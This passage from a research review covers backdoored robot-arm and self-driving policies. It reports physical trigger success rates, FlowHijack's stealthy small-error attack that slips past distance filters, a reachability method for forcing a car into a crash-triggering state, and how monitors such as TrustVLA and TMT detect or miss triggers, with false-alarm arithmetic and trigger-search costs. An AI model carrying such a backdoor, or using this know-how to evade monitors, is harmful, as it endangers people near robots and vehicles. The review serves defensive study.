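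He and colleagues also changed the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of the test pictures, and the yoga ball still triggered the backdoor every time. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a systematic test of lighting. It leaves out shadows, glare and camera motion blur, since the agent sees only still pictures.

### Results from robot arms

On a robot arm, the trigger has to work throughout a movement. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. They poisoned five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop what it was lifting when an ordinary workshop object lay near the edge of the overhead camera's view.

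Two other groups' backdoors were meant to make the arm complete a different task. Huang and colleagues used an AgileX PiPER arm, with an extra blue cup as the trigger. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues used a Franka arm, with a blue cube and the word "magic" in the instruction together as the trigger. They tested two backdoored models. When triggered, one was supposed to make the arm put a piece of fried chicken in the bin, and the other was supposed to make it put the chicken on a plate.

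| Trial | Arm and task | Attacker's aim achieved, trigger present | Ordinary task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC, sorting screws | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC, boxing parts | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | xArm 6, sorting screws | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | xArm 6, boxing parts | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
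| Huang and colleagues | PiPER, moving an object | 46 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Li and colleagues | Franka, moving an object | 50% | 60% |

As in simulation, a backdoor that made the robot drop something was easier to plant than one that made it carry out a complete task. On the industrial arms, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs. Conditions were favourable because the camera pointed down at a fixed workspace, so the trigger would have looked much the same each time.

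The PiPER arm completed the attacker's task in 57.5% of triggered runs, compared with an average of 78.2% in Huang and colleagues' simulations. Success on ordinary tasks fell further, from an average of 87% in simulation to 60% on the arm, so the lower attack rate seems to reflect a general drop in the policy's performance more than a problem with the trigger. The comparison is rough because the tasks and robots differ, and with 80 runs the true attack rate could lie anywhere between about 46% and 69%.

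The PiPER arm failed its own task in 72 of 80 runs with the cup present, but it also failed in 32 of 80 runs without the cup.

The Franka results are harder to assess. Li and colleagues mention 200 trials but do not make clear whether this is the total or the number for each attack. The 50% result also does not measure the physical trigger alone, because they used the cube and the word together, and in their simulations the word alone had worked better than the object alone.

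They also tested an earlier backdoor that makes the arm open its gripper, and it succeeded much less often on the real arm than in simulation. On the same type of policy, it succeeded in 94% of simulated runs, with a red dot drawn on the image as the trigger, but in 20% of real runs, with a blue cube in front of the arm. Part of the drop may come from replacing a drawn mark with an object. The way success was measured may also have contributed, since the measure counts runs in which the arm stays still throughout, whereas in the published example the arm lifts the chicken and then drops it.

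### A covered cup or an open drawer

All the trigger objects described so far are ones an attacker has to bring along or photograph beforehand. The triggers in *FlowHijack* are ordinary states of a scene that nobody would find odd, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a person in a plaid shirt.

The attack is aimed at π0, a policy that produces movements by flow matching. The policy starts from random noise ε and gradually turns it into a movement A. At stage τ, which runs from 0 to 1, the partly formed movement is

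A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

and the network learns to supply the velocity A − ε, which carries the noise towards the movement. The early stages determine roughly where the arm will go, and the later ones refine the path. *FlowHijack* trains the malicious behaviour into the early stages only, so the later ones still produce a smooth movement.

One version of the attack sends the arm to a fixed pose. The other adds a small error to the normal movement, so that the gripper misses its target. An extra term in the training keeps the malicious movement at about the normal speed and lets only its direction change. In one simulated movement without this term, the gripper's speed jumped to over 20 metres per second, compared with a normal peak of 6 or 7. Both figures are too high for this kind of arm, so the unit is probably wrong, but a speed monitor would easily detect the difference.

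The researchers compared both versions with BadVLA, which they adapted to π0. The table shows how often the simulated robot failed its task with the trigger present, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Trigger | BadVLA, adapted | Fixed pose | Small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White block of pixels | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| State of an object | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Something in the background | 41% | 89% | 89% |

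All three attacks worked best with the conspicuous block of pixels. The researchers suggest that how BadVLA separates triggered from ordinary images conflicts with the training of the image encoder, which has learned to recognize a cup whichever way up it is. *FlowHijack* loses less effectiveness with the other triggers because it changes how the policy produces movements. Without a trigger, its policies failed an average of 6% to 8% of tasks in the small-error version.

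The upside-down cup still triggered the backdoor at half and at double its normal size, with a failure rate above 95%, and at three different positions in the image. The size results suggest that the trigger would also work at different distances, since an object twice as far away looks half as large. When the researchers shrank the cup to 1% of its normal size, the failure rate fell to 21%.

The small error was also harder to filter out. A defence that rejects any movement ending more than 10 centimetres from the target reduced the fixed-pose attack's success rate from 100% to 17.8%, but it reduced the small-error attack's success rate only to 82.2%.

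For the physical test, the researchers trained a two-camera Franka arm on ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks on a desk and a kitchen counter. In one of the two cases they describe, the arm was supposed to pick up an ink bottle, and the trigger was a white bag in the background. In the other, it was supposed to move a bowl, and the trigger was a lid on a nearby cup. Both times the gripper stopped short and missed the object.

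The paper states that the backdoored policies "consistently fail when the trigger is present", but it doesn't give the number of runs or the success rate for the real arm. It also doesn't report how a clean policy behaved with the bag or the lid in view. This comparison matters because a policy trained on ten demonstrations per task might fail after any change in the scene. The physical test shows that the attack can work on a real arm, but the rest of the paper's argument depends on the simulations.

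Like the knife in the kitchen, a lid on a cup is a trigger that looks innocent but is easy to set off by accident. People put lids on cups every day, so the owner would soon see the robot miss often, though they might think it was just clumsy. An attacker could choose a rarer state as the trigger, but would then have to arrange it.

### Removing the backdoor with clean data

Further training on clean data gave very different results in these studies. Ni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 ordinary street pictures, and the success rate for the football trigger fell to about zero. In *FlowHijack*, 10,000 updates on clean demonstrations lowered the fixed-pose attack's success rate from 100% to 67.7% on one set of simulated tasks and from 73.3% to 55.6% on another. On Zhang and colleagues' real industrial arms, the attack still succeeded in three or four of five runs after such training,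 although a filter that edits the camera image was a more successful defence. The studies' models and planted behaviours differ too much to tell why the results varied.

### Driving a car into the trigger state

When the trigger is a combination of speeds and distances, an attacker can't place it at the roadside. Earlier attacks in simulation used trial and error to produce it. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculated how an attacker could produce the trigger while appearing to drive normally.

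They simulated a ring road 230 metres long with a single lane, on which a self-driving car follows a car driven by the attacker. Let v be the speed of the self-driving car, w the speed of the car in front and d the gap between them. The backdoor activates when

d + w·t ≤ v·t + a·t²

where t is one second and a is an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. When this condition holds, the planted behaviour is to accelerate, which closes the gap and causes a crash that the attacker can blame on the maker of the car for the insurance money. In one example, the self-driving car was travelling at about 4 metres per second and the attacker at about 2, with a gap of 2.2 metres. The left side is then 4.2 and the right side 4.5, so the backdoor activates.

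The researchers worked backwards from this condition. The backward reachable set for a time T contains every combination of v, w and d from which the attacker can reach the trigger in T seconds by accelerating or braking. Calculating this set normally requires equations for how both cars move, but nobody has them for the self-driving car because a neural network controls it. The researchers therefore recorded simulated traffic and fitted an approximate linear model to it.

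More than 99% of runs reached the trigger when they started from 1,000 random points in the calculated sets and followed the calculated instructions. From ten seconds away, one solution was to brake at only 0.07 metres per second squared, which a driver behind would barely notice, and then hold the speed.

The 99% applies to starting points that the method had already identified as suitable, and does not show how much of ordinary traffic falls within those sets. The simulation limits speed, acceleration and the gap between cars but has no other traffic rules, so "normal" driving here means physically plausible rather than legal. The trigger state is also dangerous in itself. In the example above, the two cars would collide in just over a second if neither changed speed. Ordinary drivers mostly avoid such situations, which makes accidental activation less likely, and a crash that followed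 such a situation would not look mysterious.

Li and colleagues suggest using the same calculation for defence, by training the car to avoid any state from which another driver could force it into the trigger condition. The developer would have to know or guess that condition.

### No known case in use

None of these studies reports a backdoor in a robot or vehicle that was in commercial or everyday use. Ni and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian as an example of an operational failure, not of a backdoor.

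The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because the failures described here look like ordinary ones. To find a backdoor, an investigator would have to suspect a trigger, restage the scene and compare the machine with a clean copy. Recorded camera data would help. Liu and colleagues could tell from the vehicle's logs in which runs the camera had recognised the dog, and an investigator with logs from several crashes could look for an object that appears in all of them.

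## Tests of detectors for backdoored robot policies

A detector that runs while the robot is moving could prevent a crash, whereas camera logs may help investigators afterwards. Researchers have tested several of these detectors on backdoored robot policies. The best almost always detect triggers that disrupt the policy's behaviour. They do worse when the planted behaviour resembles normal operation, and if triggers are rare, nearly all their alarms may be false.

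### Detectors that expect a wrong label

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and a backdoor usually makes it pick the same wrong label whenever the trigger is present. Older detectors rely on this. According to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022), Neural Cleanse constructs a possible trigger for each label and estimates which label the attacker chose. STRIP, whose text version failed against length triggers, checks whether the label stays the same across altered copies of an image. TeCo damages the image in different ways and compares how much damage of each kind it takes to change the label.

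A robot policy has no such label. When BadVLA's trigger is in view, the arm moves incoherently, so a detector has no single wrong output to look for. GoBA makes the arm go after the wrong object, but the arm reaches, grasps and lifts as it does in normal tasks, so a detector can't recognise the attack from one movement.

In an early test, *TrojDRL* (2019) applied Neural Cleanse to backdoored agents that played the video game Breakout. The method reconstructed a pattern close to the real trigger when the trigger was meant to cause one particular action. When there was no fixed target action, it produced a different pattern for each of the game's four actions, none of which matched the real trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) used the same game to test triggers that blend into the picture. Methods that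 clean the input worked poorly against these triggers, but the agent's internal activations still differed when a trigger was present, so Vyas and colleagues trained a detector on activations from clean play. Newer monitors for robots also examine the model's internals.

*TMT* tested four older detectors, including STRIP and TeCo, on a later version of OpenVLA. The researchers fitted each detector to clean runs of three tasks and tested it on other tasks. None of the four detected more than 6% of the triggered runs for GoBA or DropVLA, the attack that makes the gripper open. For BadVLA, STRIP detected 22.6% and the others less than 1%.

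STRIP detected only 4% of GoBA's triggered runs because its alarm threshold, which was set using three tasks, was far too high for the others. Its scores separated triggered runs from clean ones with an AUROC of 94%, so the missing label can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers set the threshold using clean runs from all the tasks, STRIP detected 80.4% of the triggered runs with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

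Another of the four, DUP-MS, had an AUROC of 0.1% on BadVLA, so triggered runs almost always scored as more normal than clean ones. Reversing the score would have detected that attack almost perfectly, but a defender who has never seen a triggered run would have no reason to reverse it.

Older methods also did poorly on real robots. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a checkerboard covering a tenth of the camera's view to trigger a harmful movement. The backdoored OpenVLA made that movement in 93% of triggered trials, averaged over four tasks. With each of six existing methods in place, the rate was still 49% to 77%. UNICORN, the one that tries to reconstruct the trigger, left it at 75%.

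Li and colleagues reduced the rate to 5% with their own method, Bera. It looks for image patches whose internal features are unlike those from clean runs and which attract unusual attention in the later layers. A second network then redraws those patches from their surroundings. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap than against the checkerboard, and the researchers suggest that triggers are harder to detect when they fit the scene.

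### TrustVLA

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included several of the same people, adds a check to this approach. It erases part of an image only after confirming that hiding that part returns the policy's internal readings to normal.

The first step measures how uncertain the policy is about each region of the image, at each layer. Fu and colleagues take the internal features for a region and pass them through the part of the model that normally scores the next token. The exponential of each score counts as evidence e_k for token k. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the uncertainty is

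U = V / (S + V), where S = Σ (e_k + 1)

U is close to one half when there is little evidence and falls towards zero as evidence grows. In a clean run, U varies across the picture. When a trigger is in view, U becomes nearly uniform in the late layers but varies unusually widely in the first layer. Fu and colleagues combine several such measurements into a score R. They set the alarm threshold τ a little above nearly all the scores from clean runs, so they need no triggered examples.

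When R exceeds τ, the monitor searches the image for the cause. It shortlists regions that receive more attention in the late layers than in the model as a whole, and groups them into small areas covering at most 16 of the image's 256 tokens, or about 6% of the picture. It then hides each area separately and recalculates R. An area passes only if hiding it brings R back to τ or below. From the areas that pass, the monitor chooses a small one whose removal lowers R a lot, fills it in to match the surroundings, and gives the edited image to the policy. If no area passes, the system is supposed to stop the robot.

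The hiding test is useful because objects the robot needs also attract attention. When Fu and colleagues chose areas by attention alone, the policy completed 74% of triggered runs, compared with 88% with the full method.

TrustVLA was tested on BadVLA and on INFUSE, an attack that hides the backdoor in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes. The attack success rate is the share of the policy's clean success rate that is lost when the trigger is present. On the longest tasks, for example, the defended policy succeeded in 92.8% of clean runs and 84.0% of runs with BadVLA's trigger, so the attack success rate was (92.8 − 84.0) / 92.8, or 9.5%. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

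| Defence | BadVLA: attack success rate | INFUSE: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression of the image | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise added to the image | 100% | 100% |
| Resetting the most altered parts of the model | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

Pruning the network did more harm than the backdoor. One INFUSE policy that Fu and colleagues pruned failed all 500 of its clean runs.

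TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs of the BadVLA policies or in another 2,000 with INFUSE. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and every run with INFUSE's trigger. Most of the remaining failures occurred because TrustVLA covered the wrong area. When the researchers gave it the trigger's exact position, the policy's success with BadVLA's trigger rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

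Keeping the false-alarm rate low requires enough clean data. In a separate test on stored measurements, the rate fell from 17.2% to 2.5% when Fu and colleagues set the threshold from 40 clean samples instead of five. Someone who moved a robot to a new kitchen would probably have to record new clean runs there.

One test ran a backdoored π0.5 policy on a real robot arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. Without the purple block, the policy put toy strawberries in a bowl in 17 of 30 runs and stacked coloured blocks in 28 of 30. With the purple block on the table, it succeeded in only one of 30 runs on each task. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 and 24 of 30, recovering most of the lost successes, but a policy without a backdoor succeeded in 26 of 30 and 30 of 30.

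Fu and colleagues also retrained the BadVLA backdoor so that triggered images would produce more normal measurements, as an attacker who knew about the detector might. TrustVLA still detected the trigger in all 50 runs at each of two settings. Fu and colleagues do not claim that it is robust against attackers who try harder to evade it.

The claims for TrustVLA cover only visual triggers that fill a small area. If the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image, there is no small area to remove. If the trigger is inseparable from an object the robot needs, filling it in may remove the object too. The upside-down cup from *FlowHijack* would be such a trigger if the robot's task were to pick up that cup. In these cases TrustVLA should raise an alarm and stop the robot, but recovery is not guaranteed. If the trigger is a word in the instruction, TrustVLA has nothing in the image to fill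 in.

The tests in *TMT* suggest that TrustVLA's success also depends on the attack. They confirm that it detects BadVLA every time. For GoBA, however, it detected 18% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 51% of clean ones, and for DropVLA it detected 0.4% of triggered runs. Unfamiliar tasks don't explain the GoBA result, because fitting TrustVLA to all the tasks barely changed the detection rate (18.6%). BadVLA's training deliberately pushes the features of triggered images far from those of ordinary ones, which presumably makes the attack easy to detect from the model's internal features. But the researchers were comparing TrustVLA with their own method, and TrustVLA's developers might have adapted it better.

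### TMT

The paper TMT proposes a monitor of the same name with two detectors. The researchers trained both on clean runs of the backdoored policy, so a defender does not need an untampered copy.

One detector examines the tokens X that enter the policy's language model. For training, the researchers mixed clean tokens with random noise ε and taught a small network f to predict ε − X. When the input contains no noise, the best prediction is −X, because the noise averages out to zero. X + f(X) should therefore be close to zero for familiar tokens and larger for unfamiliar ones. The detector's score is

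‖X + f(X)‖² / (N · d)

where N is the number of tokens and d is the number of values that represent each token. The network also receives an average of the tokens from the previous query, which tells it something about what the robot was just doing.

The second detector follows the tokens through the model. Let H_l be their representation at layer l and σ_l the usual size of the change from that layer to the next. The detector tries to predict

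Δ_l = (H_{l+1} − H_l) / σ_l

and its score is the average of its largest errors at one chosen pair of neighbouring layers. TMT raises an alarm if either detector exceeds its threshold at any point in a run. The table shows the results on tasks that neither detector had seen in training.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs with a false alarm | Average delay after the trigger appears |
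|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries |

No other method detected more than 43% of GoBA's triggered runs or 26% of DropVLA's. The paper describes the comparison as post hoc, so it may overstate TMT's advantage somewhat. When clean runs from every task were available for training, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA's triggered runs and raised false alarms in only 0.6% of clean runs. TMT could therefore work much better for an owner whose robot does the same few jobs every day than for one who keeps giving it new jobs.

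TMT reaches these detection rates only after someone has set off the backdoor at least once, even though its training data contains no triggered runs. It needs a suspicious run on a familiar task to choose which pair of layers to monitor. The first detector flags that run, and the second finds the layers where its prediction errors are most abnormal. On new tasks, nearly all detections then come from the second detector. For GoBA, it detected 83.4% of triggered runs, whereas the first detector alone detected 0.57%. If the first suspicious run were a false alarm, TMT might monitor the wrong layers.

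The researchers also tried TMT on a real WidowX arm, with GoBA as the attack and an eggplant as the trigger. In one example, the arm should have put a carrot in a pot, but it picked up a knife when the eggplant was on the table. They trained the detectors on two tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

A much simpler monitor, RND, did just as well. It is a general method for detecting unfamiliar data, and it read only the robot's state, not the camera image or the model's internals. In simulation, RND had detected 0.6% of GoBA's triggered runs on new tasks and raised false alarms in 37% of clean ones. The test on the real robot was probably easier, perhaps because the arm's movement towards the knife was distinctive. It also included only 60 clean runs, judging by the published percentages, so the absence of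 false alarms is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

*TMT* also proposes a repair. The researchers run the same simulated scene with and without the trigger and make the robot perform the same actions in both. They then train a copy of the policy to respond to both images as the original responds to the clean one. Success on triggered tasks rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and success on clean tasks changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues used similar pairs of scenes to plant a backdoor. Both methods require someone to put the trigger in the scene, so the repair is useful only to a defender who has already identified the trigger.

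### One real alarm in a thousand

As with the defection probes for language models, the value of a detection rate such as 83.4% depends on how often the trigger appears. Let π be the share of runs with the trigger, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F)

If 1 run in 10,000 is triggered, a million runs will include 100 triggered ones. At the GoBA rates, TMT would detect 83 of these and raise about 85,700 false alarms on the other 999,900 runs, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

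Training on every task the robot performs would help a lot, because the rates for familiar tasks would then apply and about 1 alarm in 64 would be real. TrustVLA's results on BadVLA look even better, with no false alarms in 2,000 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.15%. At that rate, about 1 alarm in 16 would be real.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration. The true share of triggered runs is zero for a policy with no backdoor, so every alarm is false. With a backdoored policy, triggered runs would often come together, because an object left on a counter stays there. Several alarms in the same place would be stronger evidence than one, unless an unfamiliar but harmless scene was causing them all.

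For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 12,000 runs. A tester would need about 36,000 clean runs without a false alarm to establish this rate with 95% confidence. At a minute per run, one robot would take 25 days of continuous work. The GoBA test on new tasks appears to have used 350 clean runs.

False alarms are also more disruptive on a robot than in a chatbot. A provider can have a second model check a suspicious prompt, but a robot that stops halfway through a task may have to start again. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated how low a detector's false-alarm rate must be to save time when every alarm leads to a stop and a reset. They studied ordinary failures, which occurred in 11% to 14% of their simulated runs. Even for a detector that caught every failure immediately, the limit was 2.0% to 3.3%.

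The limit on false alarms is roughly proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the share of runs that fail. If only 1 run in 10,000 failed, the limit would drop to about one false alarm in 50,000 clean runs. This assumes that a failed run only wastes time, but a triggered run could do much more damage. At the GoBA rates, the detector stops about 1,000 clean runs for each triggered run it catches. That might be worthwhile if the robot would otherwise swing a knife near someone, but not if it would drop a can of soup.

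Published false-alarm rates may also be underestimates. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitors to a false-alarm rate of 5% on one set of runs, then measured the rate on another set. One monitor's rate rose to 7.25%, and another's averaged 26.5%.

### Detection before and during use

A company can use the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues to reject a suspect language model before use, without first seeing its trigger. TrustVLA and TMT can't clear a robot policy before use, because they have nothing to detect until the trigger appears. A year without an alarm may only mean that nobody has placed the trigger object. Their advantage is that the defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker supplies it.

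The defection probes also work only once the trigger is present, but they can detect it before the model has written a word, and a provider can withhold even a finished answer. On a robot, a late alarm may be useless. TMT's alarms for GoBA came almost immediately, probably before the arm had moved far, but its alarms for DropVLA came an average of 5.68 queries after the trigger. If each query produced eight small movements, as it did when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the same type of policy, the delay was about 45 movements, and the gripper could easily have opened in that time.

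Monitors for ordinary failures have the same problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took one set of 66 failed runs and restarted the policy from many earlier moments in each. Only 14 of the runs contained any point from which the policy had a reasonable chance of finishing. The last such point typically came at step 44 of 220, while one of the monitors raised its alarms at step 133 on average. A short scripted recovery, in which the arm paused and pulled back before trying again, increased the number of recoverable runs to 33. An alarm is therefore more useful if the robot has a recovery routine to switch to.

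*PolicyCleanse* (2022) describes a way to check policies for backdoors before use. It covers agents that compete in simulated games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The method searches for moves that make the agent fail badly. It found moves close to the real triggers in backdoored agents and none that worked on clean agents. The search requires many games but no example of the trigger.

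A defender can also try to repair a model before use without looking for a trigger. The results vary widely even for models that only describe images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the model. After fine-pruning on LLaVA-1.5, two of six backdoors worked less than 1% of the time but another still worked 87% of the time, so a defender who didn't know which attack to expect couldn't rely on this method.

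### Limits on movement and extra sensors

Software outside the model can block a robot's dangerous movements whatever caused them, a defence that chatbots lack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* catalogues 61 defences, of which 46 cover the robot's actions and only 12 cover the supply chain through which backdoors enter.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a filter that uses the robot's sensors to locate obstacles and changes any movement that would make the arm, or anything it is holding, hit one. In simulation, the filter raised the share of π0.5's runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the policy also completed more of its tasks. The filter ran fast enough to work on a real Franka arm with people interfering. The tests covered ordinary collisions, but the filter would presumably also stop a backdoor from swinging the arm into a table.

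Many of the planted behaviours described so far, including those of GoBA and DropVLA, involve no collision. The small errors in *FlowHijack* mostly got past a limit on how far a movement could end from its target. A developer could add more specific rules, such as a ban on carrying knives, but a kitchen robot may need to carry them. The survey also warns that strict checks can cause frequent needless stops, and checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps.

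A filter should also be independent of the policy it protects. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a collision filter that uses the policy's own attention to identify the robot's target object and treats the rest as obstacles. This is convenient when the policy has no backdoor, but with GoBA, the attention would probably point to the attacker's object, and the filter would let the arm approach it.

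Extra sensors help if the attacker has falsified the data from one of them. A block of pixels inserted into the camera image has no counterpart in a depth scan, so a program that compared the two might expose it. If the trigger is a real object, such as a knife on a counter, the sensors' readings agree and the comparison finds nothing. Each added sensor also gives an attacker another possible trigger, such as the pressure on a robot's feet or the starting pose of its arm, unless the sensor feeds only the monitor and not the policy. The simple monitor on the WidowX arm shows that the robot's own state can be enough to reveal an attack, but the same method failed in simulation, which shows how much this depends on the task.

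## Estimating the cost of searching for an unknown trigger

A tester who wants to find a backdoor before the robot goes into use has to supply the trigger, usually without knowing what it is, whereas a runtime monitor can rely on the attacker to supply it. No published study appears to measure how long this search takes for both physical and textual triggers, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it from attack success rates and testing speeds.

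### The number of tests

Suppose that each test meets the trigger with probability q and that the backdoor then fires with probability a. A single test sets off the backdoor with probability qa, so the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − qa)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − qa) ≈ 3 / (qa)

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − qa) is close to −qa when qa is small.

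If one run in 10,000 contains the trigger and a is 0.78, about the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' best knife-triggered agent, the tester needs about 38,500 rollouts. At one minute each, they would take one robot about 640 hours, or nearly 27 days of continuous running. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If one run in 100 contained the trigger, 385 rollouts would be enough.

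The tests also have to differ from one another, because running a robot 38,500 times in the same kitchen tests only the contents of that kitchen.

The tester also has to notice when the backdoor activates. *NF-VLA* (2026) presents a robot policy that completed 1,967 of 2,000 simulated tasks, a failure rate of 1.65%. At that rate, 38,500 runs would include about 635 ordinary failures, in addition to an average of three caused by the backdoor. A robot that carries a knife to the sofa would stand out, but one that misses its target would not. The tester would have to repeat all the failed runs, ideally with a clean copy of the policy as well. Looking for clusters of failures could be misleading. In *NF-VLA*, 11 of the 33 failures came from two tasks with drawers, and a tester might mistake the drawer for a trigger.

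### Driving to Safety

The same reasoning appears in a well-known report on self-driving cars from RAND, a US research organisation. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive without a fatal failure to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their formula is

C = 1 − Rⁿ

where C is the confidence level, R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and n is the number of miles. R corresponds to 1 − qa. US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatal failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

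Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, which for deaths would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years. In the robot example, 96 activations of the backdoor would take about 1.2 million rollouts.

More common events are easier to measure. The Drive's *Waymo's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers* covers a study of about 50 million driverless miles, less than a fifth of the 275 million miles but enough to compare crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which carried out the study, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Without the mileage, outsiders can't use the formula.

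Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries. The problem is worse for backdoors because an attacker can choose when the trigger appears. A low accident rate in ordinary traffic is a reasonable guide to later ordinary traffic, but 38,500 uneventful runs show only that the trigger is rare in the test scenes. An attacker who later puts it in front of the robot raises q, the chance that it appears in a run, from 1 in 10,000 to 1. If the trigger never occurs in the test scenes, q is zero during testing and no number of tests will find it.

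A post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list about system safety, objects that the RAND calculation leaves out whatever confidence people had in the car before the driving began. Bayes' rule can include it. Let π be the probability, before any tests, that a policy has a backdoor with the assumed values of q and a, and let m be the chance that the tests miss it. If the backdoor never fires, the probability falls to

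πm / (πm + 1 − π)

With m = 0.05, a suspicion of 1% falls to 0.05%, while a suspicion of 50% falls only to 4.8%. Someone who starts at 50%, perhaps because a stranger uploaded the model, would need about 97,000 rollouts instead of 38,500 to reach 0.05%.

### Strings and objects

The tester can improve on chance by working through a list of possible triggers. For text, the list is usually too long to finish. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of exactly 32,000 allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², strings of five tokens. Trying a billion strings per second would take about a million years.

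A catalogue of 500 household objects gives only 500 possible single-object triggers and (500 × 499) / 2 = 124,750 possible pairs. If the tester deliberately puts the trigger in the scene, q, the probability that it is present, is 1. The chance of detection then depends only on a, the probability that the backdoor activates when the trigger is present. If a is 0.78, two runs miss the backdoor with probability 0.22², or about 5%. At one minute per rollout, two runs for each object (1,000 rollouts) take less than 17 hours, and two runs for each pair take 173 days.

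Putting several objects in each scene saves time. A scene with ten objects contains 45 pairs, so about 2,800 scenes could in principle cover all the pairs. In practice, the trigger's success rate, a, would probably fall, since Ni and colleagues found that their attack was more likely to fail in cluttered scenes.

These counts leave out position and viewpoint. If each object could appear in 200 arrangements, a tester would face 100,000 cases for single objects and about 5 billion for pairs. The tester can probably skip most of them, because a physical trigger normally has to work from many angles. A phrase reaches the model exactly as someone typed it, so a textual trigger can be much narrower.

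Searching a catalogue of 500 ordinary objects works only if the trigger is in it. Several physical triggers that researchers have tested would be missing, including an upside-down cup, a specially textured object and the starting pose of an arm. Dividing the range of each of an arm's six joints into ten steps gives a million poses. But some textual triggers are easy to guess. A tester who suspects that a model reacts to dates can try every year of this century in a hundred prompts. The gap between 500 and 3 × 10²² therefore comes from comparing an easy physical trigger with a hard textual one, and other examples would narrow or even reverse it.

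Triggers that combine several conditions make both kinds of search harder. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) found that robot-policy backdoors that needed three conditions at once did not fire on any partial combination, although a two-condition version sometimes did. A tester who can't find the conditions one at a time has to find them all together. Three independent conditions that each occur in one run in 100 occur together in one run in a million, which raises the number of rollouts needed from 38,500 to about 3.85 million. If one condition is an arbitrary phrase, testing every object in the catalogue won't help. However, the attacker also has to arrange all the conditions at the right moment.

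### Shortcuts

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues avoids searching the whole vocabulary by trying only strings from the text that a backdoored language model leaks under 510 decoding settings. The search is also shorter when part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. If three tokens are enough, there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible strings, and if one is enough, there are 32,000, few enough for a tester to try them all.

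No one seems to have found an equivalent leak in vision-language-action policies. An embodied planner that answers in text might leak the name of its trigger object, especially if the attacker trained it on written reasoning such as Zhan and colleagues' "KNIFE law". Testing this would require neither a robot nor a simulator, but nobody appears to have reported doing so.

A tester has fewer possible triggers to search when a robot works in a limited area. In a single warehouse, for example, the tester can list the objects, places and floor surfaces and ignore most others. This protects well against triggers that the robot would meet by accident, but an attacker can still bring in something new. For vehicles, a developer could use the reachability calculation from Li and colleagues to find which traffic situations lead to a suspected trigger state, and test those first.

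Simulators also allow a guided search, in which each run suggests what to try next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, used one to find objects that make robot policies behave dangerously. They recorded where the arm moved in normal runs and placed a hazard near its path. After each unsuccessful run, they moved the hazard closer to where the arm had gone:

p_{k+1} = p_k + α · (x* − p_k) / ‖x* − p_k‖

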